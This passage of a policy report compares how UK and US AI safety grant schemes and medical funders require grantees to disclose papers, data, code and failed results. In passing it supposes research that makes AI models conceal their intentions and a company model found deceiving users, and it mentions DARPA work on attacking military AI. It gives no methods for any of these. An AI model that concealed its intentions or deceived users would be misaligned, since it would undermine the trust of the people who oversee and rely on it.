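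Outsiders can also request a report under the Freedom of Information Act. The agreement gives DSIT "absolute discretion" to decide whether an exemption applies, and DSIT may release information about a grantee without consulting the grantee first. A journalist or researcher therefore has some chance of seeing results from a project that never led to a paper. This is a poor substitute for routine disclosure, because someone has to suspect that a report is interesting before asking for it.

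AISI has published the full list of projects, so anyone can look up a team and check whether it has released anything. The list partly serves the same purpose as a clinical trials register, but a register entry also records which outcomes the team planned to measure. Someone with only a project title can tell that a team has published nothing, but not that it ran four experiments and wrote up only the two that succeeded. DSIT has the right to publish each grant agreement after removing confidential information, and the milestones in those agreements would help show what each team had planned.

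It is too early to judge the programme by its grantees' publications. AISI recommended that projects across the coalition last between 6 and 24 months, so the shortest could have ended by the summer of 2026, but some teams will probably be working until 2028. The standard agreement does not require grantees to publish, so a count of their papers would not measure compliance, though it could show how much alignment researchers share voluntarily.

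### The earlier grants with UKRI

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, had stronger terms. It funded research on protecting society from the effects of AI, for example in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, rather than on making the models themselves safer. AISI's *Grants* reports that the institute selected 20 projects. The institute ran the scheme with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which mostly supports universities, and Innovate UK, which mostly supports businesses. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

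AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a list of questions and answers for applicants, states that grantees own the intellectual property they create. In return, they must "make every reasonable effort" to share the knowledge from their projects with the public. They must also release any software under an open-source licence, which lets other people use and change it. UKRI can agree to exceptions in writing.

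This duty is broader than a free-access duty because it covers knowledge rather than papers. A team whose early-warning system failed to predict any disruption would still have learned something, and should make a reasonable effort to tell people. But the duty has no deadline and doesn't specify where the results should go, so UKRI would find it hard to prove that a team had made too little effort. The software rule is much easier to check because UKRI only has to see whether the code is online with an open-source licence.

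UKRI's own open-access policy, which follows Plan S, probably applied to university teams as well. The document for applicants doesn't mention the policy by name, but it states that the grants came under UKRI's standard terms. It is less certain whether businesses had to follow the policy, because their awards came under Innovate UK's terms.

The table compares the scheme with the Alignment Project's grants from DSIT.

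| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project (DSIT grants) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual maximum grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Free access to papers | Probably required of universities | No rule in the standard agreement |
| Other findings | Every reasonable effort to tell the public | Final report to AISI |
| Software | Open-source licence, unless UKRI agrees otherwise | No rule in the standard agreement |
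| Progress reports | Every quarter, with a further report at the end | Normally every month |
| If reports are late or inadequate | UKRI may suspend the grant and withhold payments | DSIT may refuse to pay a claim |

AISI thus asked more of grantees who received up to £200,000 than of those who could receive five times as much, probably because it used UKRI's paperwork for the smaller grants. UKRI specialises in funding research, and its standard terms reflect years of argument over access to papers. DSIT's agreement is suitable for almost any government grant, and has detailed rules on lobbying, gifts, bad debts and the use of logos, but little that is specific to research.

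AISI may also have wanted more freedom to keep research private in the Alignment Project. Research on how a model might escape control is more open to misuse than research on the resilience of hospitals, and the project had to suit company funders and investors. These reasons would justify exceptions to a duty to disclose, but they don't explain why there is no duty at all. The earlier scheme already allowed exceptions with UKRI's written agreement.

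UKRI is a member of the Alignment Project's coalition. If it funds some of the projects directly, it may apply its usual terms to them, and two teams in the same programme could then have quite different duties to disclose their work.

### ARIA's plan for a secure laboratory

ARIA thought about secrecy more deliberately. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, originally aimed to keep a powerful AI system inside a secure facility and use it to build narrower systems for critical infrastructure, such as power networks. Each narrower system would come with a mathematical guarantee that it was safe in its intended setting.

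The programme needed two kinds of research with very different disclosure problems. One was the development of tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams of mathematicians and computer scientists, many at universities such as Oxford, York and Pisa, designing a common language for describing the world and stating safety requirements. Their main output will be a dissertation-length definition of the language, which other teams will then build software around. Engineers need to read the definition to use the language, so the researchers have a practical reason to share it, at least within the programme.

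In June 2025 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for an £18 million grant to one organisation, which would host all the machine-learning work until the end of 2027. The organisation would have to work under tight security and guard against leaks of model weights and specific ideas for algorithms. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, can run the model.

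Companies that sell access to their models already commonly protect the weights. Protecting algorithmic ideas goes much further, because many machine-learning papers describe new algorithms. Researchers at the planned organisation might have had little to publish, which would have left an open-access mandate with almost nothing to apply to.

ARIA's stated reason was the "global significance" of the technology and the harm that could follow if the organisation managed risks or security badly. Most exceptions in the older disclosure rules protect patients' privacy, commercial interests or state secrets. ARIA, by contrast, worried that the research itself could make AI more powerful in the wrong hands. This problem is more serious for AI safety than for most medical research, since a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable.

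### Leaving the decision to a board

ARIA set no requirements for how the organisation should handle its intellectual property. Instead, it asked each applicant to propose a policy and answer these questions:

- How will you decide whether to protect an invention, and whether to use a patent or keep it as a trade secret?
- How will you decide when to release an invention openly in the public interest?
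- What licences, if any, will you offer for the technology?
- How will you stop the intellectual property from passing to another body that doesn't share the organisation's mission?

Applicants could treat ARIA's standard terms as the default and argue for any changes. ARIA would then consider their answers when assessing the organisation's legal structure, governance and security.

ARIA also set conditions on who would make the decisions. The organisation had to be a UK-based non-profit. It needed a diverse board whose only mission was to ensure that it developed, used and released its technology "in service of humanity and society at large". ARIA barred companies and universities from hosting the work themselves because it didn't expect them to meet its governance and security standards. They could, however, set up a separate non-profit.

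The board would in effect have served in place of a disclosure rule. NIH and the European Commission specify what grantees must release and try to check that they do. ARIA wanted to choose trustworthy people, give them the right incentives and let them decide each case. This has an advantage when nobody can predict what the research will produce, because a rule that ARIA wrote in 2025 might have forced the organisation to publish something dangerous in 2027, or to hide something that had become harmless.

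The disadvantage is that outsiders would have struggled to tell good judgment from self-interest. The organisation needed at least £3.6 million from sources other than ARIA, and ARIA asked it to find a way to support itself in the long term. A board that needed income could persuade itself that a profitable method was too dangerous to release. ARIA partly anticipated this and asked applicants how they would prevent future profits from compromising the mission. But the call did not require the board to publish its reasons for withholding a result, or even a list of what it had withheld. A Horizon Europe team that closes a dataset must at least record why, and should normally publish a description of the data.

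ARIA expected the organisation to share some information privately. Applicants had to explain how they would work with AISI, similar institutes abroad and leading AI companies, and how they would help spread "safety-critical information". The organisation also had to report its progress and costs to ARIA every quarter, though ARIA called this reporting "light touch".

The technology might have made some secrecy easier to accept. The programme's tools are meant to produce proof certificates, which are arguments that a computer can check efficiently. A certificate would show that a control system meets its safety requirements in a mathematical model of its surroundings. The operator of a power network could in principle check the certificate without seeing the powerful AI that helped produce it. The operator would still need to see the requirements and the model, because a proof based on an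 unrealistic model would give little assurance about a real network.

### The programme since the call

ARIA planned to tell applicants its decision in November 2025. By September 2026 the programme had changed. ARIA now describes the aim as using "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical computer and physical systems. The programme still has a tooling part, but Technical Area 2, which used to be the machine-learning work, now covers applications. This suggests that ARIA did not go ahead with the £18 million organisation in the form it had advertised. If so, its idea of leaving disclosure to a specially designed board remains untested.

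The change also affects the software tools. Under the 2025 plan, their developers would have handed maintenance to the new organisation in August or September 2027. Unless ARIA has found another maintainer, potential users could be left with tools that nobody updates. Their licence to read and copy the code would be much less useful once the tools stopped working with other software.

ARIA's website lists the theory projects, their leaders, and whether each project is active or closed. Much of this work is pure mathematics with no obvious route to misuse, and researchers in these fields commonly post preprints. Disclosure may be harder in the programme's new cybersecurity track, which was accepting applications in September 2026. A team that uses AI to verify a critical system may find a way to break into it, and would need to let the operator fix the fault before telling anyone else.

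## Disclosure terms in US federal AI safety awards

US agencies tend to apply their general research rules to AI safety, so a grantee's duties depend on which agency pays. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields, expects grantees to publish and requires a short public report on every project. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the military, expects some of its AI security research to be secret. A 1985 presidential directive limits either agency's power to restrict unclassified research.

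### A programme with private partners

In February 2023 NSF issued *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for proposals on how to make systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars, safe in conditions their designers had not tested. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only universities and non-profit organisations could apply.

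NSF's call covered obvious failures and less obvious ones, such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". It excluded research on defending systems against attackers. This exclusion probably spared NSF some of the hardest decisions about disclosure, because research on attacks is among the easiest to misuse.

NSF's partners were the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards. According to ExecutiveGov, these went to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each.

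NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. The partners could observe the process and read proposals and anonymous reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. NSF also gives the partners information from grantees' annual and final reports. Because NSF made all the awards, grantees had to follow only one funder's terms, whereas in Britain's Alignment Project the terms can depend on which funder pays.

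### Papers, data and code

NSF's general award guide contains most of its disclosure terms. In *Chapter XI*, NSF expects investigators to submit all significant findings for publication promptly. This edition of the guide postdates the programme's application deadlines, so the wording for the first awards may differ. NSF's general grant conditions also include an article on sharing findings, data and other products, which makes sharing a term of the award (NSF, 2024).

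NSF expects investigators to publish significant findings promptly, which goes further than requiring free access to papers. But NSF would find this hard to enforce, because investigators judge which findings are significant and "promptly" sets no deadline. A team whose method failed could sincerely decide that the failure was not worth a paper.

NSF does not normally approve papers in advance. Investigators are responsible for what they write and where they submit it, unless the award provides otherwise. NSF asks for access to a copy after publication. Grantees usually own their inventions and may patent them, which can delay a paper. They can ask for more time to disclose an invention or apply for a patent, but NSF can refuse if the extension would unacceptably restrict publication.

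NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) tightened several terms for awards made on or after 22 January 2026.

| Output | Older terms | Awards from 22 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal and conference papers | Deposit in NSF's repository; free within 12 months of publication | Deposit of the accepted manuscript by the time of publication; no embargo |
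| Data behind a paper | Sharing expected within a reasonable time | Public when the paper appears, unless the data plan justifies an exception |
| Software | Sharing encouraged | Public sharing expected within a reasonable time |
| Significant findings | Prompt submission for publication expected | No change |

Both sets of terms cover peer-reviewed conference papers, so they suit machine learning better than the NIH policy does. According to NC State University Libraries' *National Science Foundation Public Access Policy*, awards made before 8 December 2025 keep the 12-month limit, so the programme's first grantees can still delay free access to their papers.

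The change for software may matter more to AI safety than the end of the embargo, because another team that can read the preprint may still struggle to repeat an experiment without the code. The new terms also call for permissive licences when a grantee does not need to keep legal rights as an incentive to develop the work. This may partly address GAO's complaint that NSF had not settled what readers could do with papers.

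Applicants must now request exceptions to data sharing in the plan they submit with their proposal. NSF's examples of acceptable reasons include people's privacy, the validity of the results and the investigators' legitimate interests. They do not include the risk of misuse, though the list is open-ended. Timing is a bigger problem, because a team may not know its data are dangerous until it has collected them. The team can adjust the plan later, but it needs NSF's written approval if doing so changes the project's objectives or scope.

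Reviewers consider the plan when they judge a proposal's merit, whereas an NIH plan does not affect the score. An applicant who wants to keep data closed therefore has to persuade the people deciding whether to fund the project.

For research on certain enhanced pathogens, NSF adds special conditions to the award, and both NSF and a committee at the institution must review a plan to reduce the risks. These rules cover only the life sciences, so a study of dangerous abilities in AI models would not trigger them.

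### Proposals to strengthen the duty to publish

STM, a publishers' association, reports in *Comments on NSF public access policy still open* that an earlier draft of NSF's guide contained a new requirement for grantees to publish their results. NSF put off the new guide and has been issuing some of its policies separately. The January 2026 notice did not include this requirement.

A strict duty to publish in a journal would be awkward because editors can reject a paper. Grantees have more control over whether they submit a paper, post a preprint or file a report.

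In June 2026, NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced another draft, which would replace the guide with the NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, found that the draft's summary disallows publication costs, but its budget instructions still list page charges and data deposit fees as allowable. A ban would probably do less harm in machine learning, where the main conferences post papers free of charge, than in fields that rely on expensive journals.

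The draft would also let NSF reduce, suspend or end an award because of "changes in priorities". If NSF used this power on a safety project, the researchers might lose the money they needed to finish and write up their experiments. NSF accepted comments on the draft until 24 August 2026.

### A public report on every project

NSF already imposes a modest duty on grantees to report results. Within 120 days of the end of a grant, the principal investigator must submit a project outcomes report written for the general public. The report briefly describes the project and its outcomes, and NSF posts it online exactly as submitted.

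If the report is missing, NSF delays further funding instalments and the review of pending proposals for every principal investigator and co-investigator on the award. The same penalty applies to missing annual and final reports. This gives NSF leverage over individual scientists after a project has ended, which NIH largely lacks. The penalty should work best on scientists who regularly apply to NSF and have little effect on those who have left for industry.

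The penalty makes submitting nothing risky, but it does not ensure that the report is informative. Unlike a clinical trial team, an NSF investigator writes a short summary and can choose what to emphasise. A report could describe the two methods that worked, mention the students who trained on the project, and leave out the method that failed.

Grantees give NSF more detailed information in their annual and final reports, and NSF shares it with the programme's private partners. The outcomes report is the only one of the three that the call says NSF will post publicly. Grantees also meet once a year to discuss their work, so they may hear about each other's failures even if others do not.

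### Following an award through the public record

An outsider who wants to know what a project found can start with its abstract. GrantEngine, a site that collects funding records, publishes part of the abstract for one award supported by NSF and Open Philanthropy. The team planned to test its methods in several driving scenarios using F1Tenth, a set of small autonomous vehicles with a simulator.

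The next step is to search for the award number in NSF's repository, which lists the award's papers and shows when each will become free to read. In January 2026, a search for an unrelated award on NSF's site returned papers that would not be free until September or November. The last step is to read the outcomes report once the project has ended.

Suppose the F1Tenth team tests a method in five scenarios and it keeps the vehicles safe in three. If the team publishes a paper about only those three, a reader who finds it in the repository could not tell from it that two scenarios were missing. The team might mention them in the outcomes report but would not have to.

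Applicants to the NSF programme had to include a validation plan for testing their safety claims, and larger projects had to run experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF's staff can compare this plan with what the team reports, and the private partners had access to the proposals, but the public usually sees only the abstract. If NSF published each validation plan at the start of an award, readers could make the same comparison using something closer to a clinical trial register. This would add little cost because the plans already exist. Applicants might then write vaguer plans, and some would worry about competitors copying their ideas.

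Many of the outcomes reports are not due yet. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes one of the smaller projects, led by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania. If it began in late 2023 and lasted the full three years, its public report would be due in early 2027. A four-year project would report a year later.

### Directive 189 and the freedom to publish

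NSF's terms encourage disclosure, and National Security Decision Directive 189 stops agencies from preventing it in most university research. The Reagan administration issued the directive in September 1985, when it feared that the Soviet Union and its allies were using American technology to strengthen their armed forces. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the directive's text, cites a National Academy of Sciences study that found a good deal of technology had leaked, but universities and open scientific communication had played only a minor part.

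The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. This means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It does not include commercial research or product development that organisations normally keep private. The rules work as follows:

1. Before making an award, the agency decides whether the research needs to be classified.
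2. If it does, the agency controls the results through the usual secrecy procedures.
3. The agency reviews its awards periodically in case any later need classification.
4. If the research is unclassified, the agency cannot restrict how researchers conduct or report it, except where a statute provides for this.

In a 2010 memo, FAS reported, Under Secretary Carter told Defense Department staff that the department would not restrict the disclosure of fundamental research unless it was classified. The memo was nearly identical to one from 2008. The department may have repeated the rule because officials had kept adding restrictions, but FAS could not tell what prompted the second memo.

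*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. Another weakness is that the definition of fundamental research depends on what scientists ordinarily publish. If AI researchers began keeping a certain kind of result private, an agency could argue more easily that such work was no longer fundamental.

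On a plain reading, the directive lets an agency restrict the release of fundamental AI safety research only by classifying it, unless a statute allows other conditions. Suppose a university team with a federal grant finds a reliable way to make AI models conceal their intentions. The agency might prefer a six-month delay while companies fix the problem, or release only to approved researchers, but it could not impose either condition without such a statute. Classification would keep the method from attackers, but also from most of the safety researchers who could work on a defence. The team could voluntarily delay the paper, and many researchers probably would if the agency explained the risk.

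The directive protects researchers from government restrictions but does not require them to publish. The same team could abandon the work and tell nobody without breaching the directive. A company might also offer access to its model on condition that it could veto the paper. The directive limits federal agencies, so it would not obviously prevent such a deal, though NSF expects grantees to publish, which would be a reason to refuse.

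### Secret work on battlefield AI

DARPA expected to need classification for its programme on attacks against military AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) says that the military wants to put AI into more of its systems. It invited teams to develop ways of attacking the AI in autonomous ground vehicles and drones, so that government testers could find weaknesses before an enemy did. This work is close to the research on adversaries that NSF had excluded from its own programme.

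DARPA offered research contracts and "other transactions", a more flexible kind of agreement, rather than grants. It expected the work to take place at three levels:

- unclassified;
- controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government requires people to protect;
- SECRET, a level of classified information.

The lead organisation had to be American and able to handle SECRET material. It needed at least three managers who were US citizens with final SECRET clearances, and enough cleared technical staff. It also had to show that it could have approved premises and a secure computer system within 90 days of the contract. Many university AI groups would struggle to meet these conditions, especially those that rely on students from abroad.

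A separate DARPA guide sets out what is classified, and DARPA strongly encouraged applicants to read it before preparing a proposal. The guide is itself controlled information. DARPA sent it only to eligible organisations that asked, so outsiders can't read the rules that determine which findings will be secret.

The SECRET work fits easily with Directive 189, under which classification is the means of control and agencies must consider it before making an award. The middle level is harder to reconcile, because there the government restricts unclassified information. The directive allows this if the work is not fundamental research or if a statute authorises the restriction. Tools for attacking a particular military drone would probably count as restricted development. A university subcontractor studying why image-recognition models fail in general would have a better claim to publish freely.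 The directive covers both contracts and grants, so the form of the award does not settle whether the university can publish. The university would therefore be wise to agree with DARPA in writing which tasks are fundamental before work begins.

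## Applying the funders' rules to AI safety research

Neither Britain's Alignment Project nor NSF's safety programme requires a team to publish the outcome of each experiment it planned. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a British health funder, comes closer: its contracts require researchers to publish a full report in its own free journal. This model began in one programme, Health Technology Assessment, and spread to four others in 2013 (Wright, Williams and colleagues, 2018, *A novel approach to sharing all available information from funded health research*). These programmes fund interview studies and reviews of existing evidence as well as trials, so the rule is a useful precedent for other kinds of research.

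The table compares it with the other funders' rules. The last column gives the best compliance figure for each, but the figures measure different things.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they disclose | By when | Where | Exceptions | Who checks | On breach | Best compliance figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, papers | Award holders | Accepted manuscripts | Publication | PubMed Central | None for small or shared awards | NIH, partly by automatic check | Next payment delayed | 83% of papers, 2008–13 |
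| NIH, data | Award holders | Data, published or not | Publication or end of award | Usually an established repository | Ethical, legal, technical | NIH, mainly by reading plans | Up to loss of the award | None known |
| NIH, trials | Teams running NIH-funded trials | Registration and summary results | A year after the main measurements | ClinicalTrials.gov | Extensions and waivers | NIH | Next payment delayed | 96% reported, 37% on time (due 2020–22) |
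| NIHR, reports | Teams in five programmes | A full report | A date planned for each project | NIHR Journals Library | Some abandoned studies | NIHR | Breach of contract | 98% of projects commissioned after 2002, in one programme |
| Plan S | Grantees of member funders | Papers | Publication | Journal or repository | Set by each funder | Each funder | Set by each funder | 90% of articles, 2024, at one funder |
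| Horizon Europe | Grantees | Papers, data and other results | Publication for papers; no fixed date for the rest | Any trusted repository | None for papers; wide for data | European Commission | Grant reduced | 86% of 2019 papers free, under Horizon 2020 |
| NSF, outcomes reports | Principal investigators | A short public summary | 120 days after the grant ends | NSF's website | Author chooses what to include | NSF | Further funding delayed | None known |
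| Alignment Project (DSIT) | Grantees | A final report, to AISI only | End of project | Not public | Not applicable | AISI | DSIT may refuse to pay | No public duty to measure |

### What the better-kept rules have in common

NIHR has the strongest record in the table. In *Avoiding waste of research resource*, Turner, Wright and colleagues (2013) followed 628 Health Technology Assessment projects whose draft reports were due by December 2011. NIHR had published 582 reports (92.7 per cent) and expected 19 more. Thirteen teams had abandoned their studies, 12 had sent in reports that did not lead to publication, and only two had sent nothing. NIHR's own coordinating centre did the counting, but the reports are public, so an outsider could check the count.

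Officials don't need expertise to enforce a rule like this, because they only have to check whether a report is in the library. They can check just as easily for a manuscript in PubMed Central or a trial's results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and compliance with all three rules eventually passed 80 per cent. Data are much harder to judge. Under Horizon 2020, outsiders could fetch only about a third of the datasets grantees had deposited.

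Under these three rules, everything also goes to a single archive, which officials can compare with a list of awards. Horizon 2020, by contrast, accepted many repositories. Most of its papers were free to read, but the Commission could not tell from grantees' reports whether the grantees had met its detailed terms.

Compliance with NIH's rule on papers was levelling off at about 75 per cent before the agency began to hold back payments. A French example suggests that holding back money is not always enough. Alix-Doucet, Vinatier and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*, traced 93 completed trials run by Rennes University Hospital. When the French health ministry funds such a trial, it keeps back 10 per cent of the budget until the team reports its results. Six ministry-funded trials had reported nothing, even though the ministry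 was holding about €261,000 for them. This count doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the ministry-funded trials that did report.

Five of the six teams said publication was underway, and two had already sent a paper to a journal. An NIH grantee can usually end a payment hold with a ten-minute deposit, whereas these teams had to finish a paper and get it through peer review. Withholding payment probably works best when grantees can quickly meet the condition themselves.

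The evidence for a general rule is weak, because there are only a few cases and most come from medicine. Funders also tend to adopt these features together, so nobody can say how much a single repository would achieve without a penalty. A funder can calculate a compliance rate only for outputs it can check, so the rules that are hardest to check often have no figure. Withholding payment has the firmest support, because NIH and Wellcome each added this penalty to an existing rule and compliance then rose.

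### Public money and named grantees

The taxpayer's argument for free access applies to AI safety with little change. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* whether the idea of a public good helps explain the problems advanced AI creates. Economists use the term for something that anyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a weather forecast. A safety finding meets that definition only once people can read it.

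In ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, the policy analyst Aaron Dorshow argues for more federal money. He says that AI companies put their effort into competing to build more advanced models, and that research on making AI reliable is too hard for the market to supply at the pace needed. If governments pay for this research because everyone needs it and companies underinvest in it, they have a strong reason to make sure everyone gets the results.

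NIH's argument that researchers owe trial participants a contribution to knowledge is weaker here, because most AI safety experiments have no patients. The case for requiring researchers to report results has to rest on wasted money and on the harm that could follow if developers rely on a method others have already found to fail.

The administrative side of the analogy is sound. A government safety grant has a named recipient, a signed agreement and a schedule of payments, which is all NIH needed to hold payments. British universities are also used to reporting results. According to NIHR Southampton BRC, a hospital research centre, principal investigators with UKRI money must update their research outcomes every year in Researchfish, an online system, and funders may impose sanctions on those who don't.

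A US agency could try a reporting duty without rewriting its general terms. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that agencies can set rules on AI for a single funding opportunity, though very few do. The review behind that finding, *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), concerns how grantees use AI rather than how they disclose safety research. It also warns that agencies may see little of what grantees do and so be unable to pass on what worked. Adding a reporting duty to one call for proposals would be an easy way to test whether reporting fixes that problem.

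### Papers that are already free

About 80 per cent of papers at the main machine-learning conferences are on arXiv, so the most obvious objection to a mandate is that safety researchers already share their papers. But publishing habits in machine learning may be a poor guide to safety projects in other subjects. AISI reports that the Alignment Project's grantees work in fields such as economics and cognitive science, and include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems.

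If most safety researchers already post preprints, a free-access requirement will make few additional papers free. Suppose a hypothetical government program funds 60 safety projects, the number in the Alignment Project's first round. Forty-five teams write one paper each, and 40 of them would have made it free anyway. The other 15 teams write nothing. Requiring free access would make at most five more papers free, while requiring every team to report its results could add 15 reports.

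| Duty | Most it could add | At 50% compliance | At 90% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free access to papers | 5 papers | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Results report | 15 reports | 7 or 8 | 13 or 14 |

The result depends on how many papers would have stayed behind a paywall and how many projects would have produced no paper. If grantees comply equally with both duties, the free-access duty adds more only when the first number is larger. Here, that means more than 15 of the 45 papers would have to be paywalled without a rule. If 80 per cent of the papers were free anyway, the free-access duty could add nine. That is fewer than the 15 projects without a paper, but more than a results-reporting duty would add at 50 per cent compliance.

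The example treats a report and a paper as equally valuable, which they may not be. It also assumes none of the 15 teams that published no paper would have described their work in a blog post or a talk. On the other hand, it leaves out the failed experiments of the 45 teams that did publish, which a results report would also cover.

The free-access duty is still worth having because it costs so little: NIH spent less than $50 on each paper its policy covered.

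### Failed experiments, code and logs

The results that a safety researcher most needs from other teams may never become papers. At Rennes, Alix-Doucet and colleagues found that, after adjusting for factors such as size and budget, the odds of publication were nearly five times as high for trials with a positive main result as for trials with a negative one. The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small. When asked why they had not published their main results, investigators most often cited lack of time, and none cited the cost of publication. A funder that only pays publication charges would therefore not address the problem.

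*Exploring the perspectives of selectors and collecters of trial outcome data*, an interview study, reports that when the money ends, staff move to new jobs and unwritten papers become a lower priority. British teams said they made sure to publish one main paper but often left other planned papers unwritten. AI safety teams on grants of 6 to 24 months are likely to have the same difficulty.

AI systems that carry out research could make these missing results more harmful. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that such systems learn from the published record and so inherit its shortage of null results. A system that searches the literature for untested ideas may pick one that several teams have already tried and abandoned. The paper recommends that the field build an index of null results. Grant reports could supply some of these results, but only from projects the funder supports.

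Code is easier to deal with, because a funder can require a team to deposit it and then check that it is there. Evaluation logs, which record what researchers asked a model and how it answered, are just as easy to deposit and may be more informative. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices a researcher can make when testing a model, including which model to use, how to word the instructions and which runs to report. A researcher can keep changing these until the hoped-for result appears. If the team deposits all its logs, readers can see how many versions it tried.

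Grantees often cannot give others access to the model they tested, because a company owns it. They can at least record exactly which version they tested and when. The logs matter even more in that case, because the company may later change or withdraw the model, making the experiment impossible to repeat.

### When a company is a partner

A company that shares an unreleased model, its weights or internal test results with a research team will reasonably expect the team to keep them confidential. A funder can accept this and still require the team to publish its findings. Horizon Europe does something similar when it requires authors to name a company's software but not to give readers access to it.

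Findings and confidential inputs are not always easy to separate. If the finding is that a particular company's model deceives its users, the company may regard both the model's name and the prompts that revealed the deception as confidential. The partners should list the protected inputs before work begins, when nobody knows which results will be embarrassing. The company could ask to remove anything on the list from the paper but could not add to the list after seeing the results.

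Some companies would refuse to take part on these terms, and the funder would have to decide how much the project needed their models. It might accept a stricter agreement for a study that is impossible without access to an unreleased system. If it did, it should say publicly that the company can restrict what the team reports, so that readers know the team may have left out findings.

### Who pays for safety research

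The strongest objection is that government grants pay for only a small part of the field. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what private funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Private funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
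| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF, funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $29 million | About $50 million |
| Total | About $554 million | About $1.8 billion |

Many of these figures are guesses based on public information, and some count the same money twice. They also include training and policy work, not just research. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure could instead be too low, because it covers only publicly disclosed grants.

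There seems to be no reliable total for government funding of AI safety research. The Alignment Project has £27 million, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, and NSF's safety programme announced $10.9 million in awards. Together these come to roughly $130 million over several years, some of it private money. That sum excludes military research and the cost of running government institutes such as AISI. NSF also supports related work through its other AI grants. FAS's *Trust Issues* estimated that about 6 per cent of NSF's AI funding went each year to robustness (making systems work reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and about 2 per cent to interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs).

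Companies' own spending is harder still to measure. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing and suggested that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used an AI model to sort the titles of companies' publications into safety and other research. That method misses the work companies choose not to publish, which a disclosure duty would affect most.

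It would take a law, like the 2007 statute on clinical trials, to cover research that a company pays for itself. But private foundations could attach the same terms to their grants as governments do, as Wellcome and the Gates Foundation did for medical papers. Manifund, one of the smaller funders in the digest, already runs a platform on which everything is public. If Coefficient Giving alone required results reports, the requirement would cover far more money than the Alignment Project has to spend.

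Governments could also attach conditions to other kinds of support. AI Now Institute's *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public* proposes that Congress place enforceable conditions on all federal investment in AI firms. One condition could require firms to report safety results, though companies would probably resist this more than universities would.

The government's share may also grow. Dorshow wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act as a first step towards more funding. Congress Docket's *H.R. 6402* describes another bill, which would have the National Academy of Sciences set up a grant programme for safe AI research. The programme's director would consult the public on its principles and then send Congress a detailed proposal. Disclosure terms would be much easier to write at that stage than after researchers had started receiving money without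 them.

### Would strict terms drive applicants away?

The Alignment Project had far more applicants than it could fund. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI, and about one in 13 succeeded. AISI turned down 41 proposals it had shortlisted. A funder in that position could lose many applicants and still fill a round with credible projects.

A government funder that mandates open access for AI safety research might lose the applicants it most wants to keep. Researchers with the best alternatives can most easily turn down a grant, and their alternatives are improving as private funding grows. Teams with a company partner or a patentable idea would also be more likely to object. A government that acted alone would carry most of this risk, because many applicants' next-best funder would not impose the same mandate.

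A requirement to write a short report is unlikely to drive away many applicants. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million, along with computing power and help from AISI's researchers, which is a lot to give up to avoid the report. Researchers have also accepted heavier requirements elsewhere. NIHR's grantees write full reports that go through peer review, and when academics threatened to leave a London funder over its open-access plans, apparently none of them withdrew an application.

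NIHR's high publication rate doesn't show who never applied. A funder could find out more by asking shortlisted applicants who withdraw why they did so, or by including the new terms in only one of two similar calls and comparing the applications.

### Proposals already published

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for government funders to require both registration and a results report from AI safety grantees. Several authors have suggested parts of the idea, but most would put someone other than a funder in charge.

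Aaron Scher came closest to applying the funders' rules to AI safety research in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. He imagined a database where researchers would record their plans before starting experiments, linked to a journal that would promise to publish the results, whatever they were. Researchers could then avoid repeating one another's failures, and automated systems might one day draw on thousands of small results that no person would have time to read.

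Scher came to doubt the idea because it would cost a lot and probably fail. Researchers might not take part, or might write up weak work. A failed experiment is little evidence against a method if the team ran it badly. Scher preferred cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

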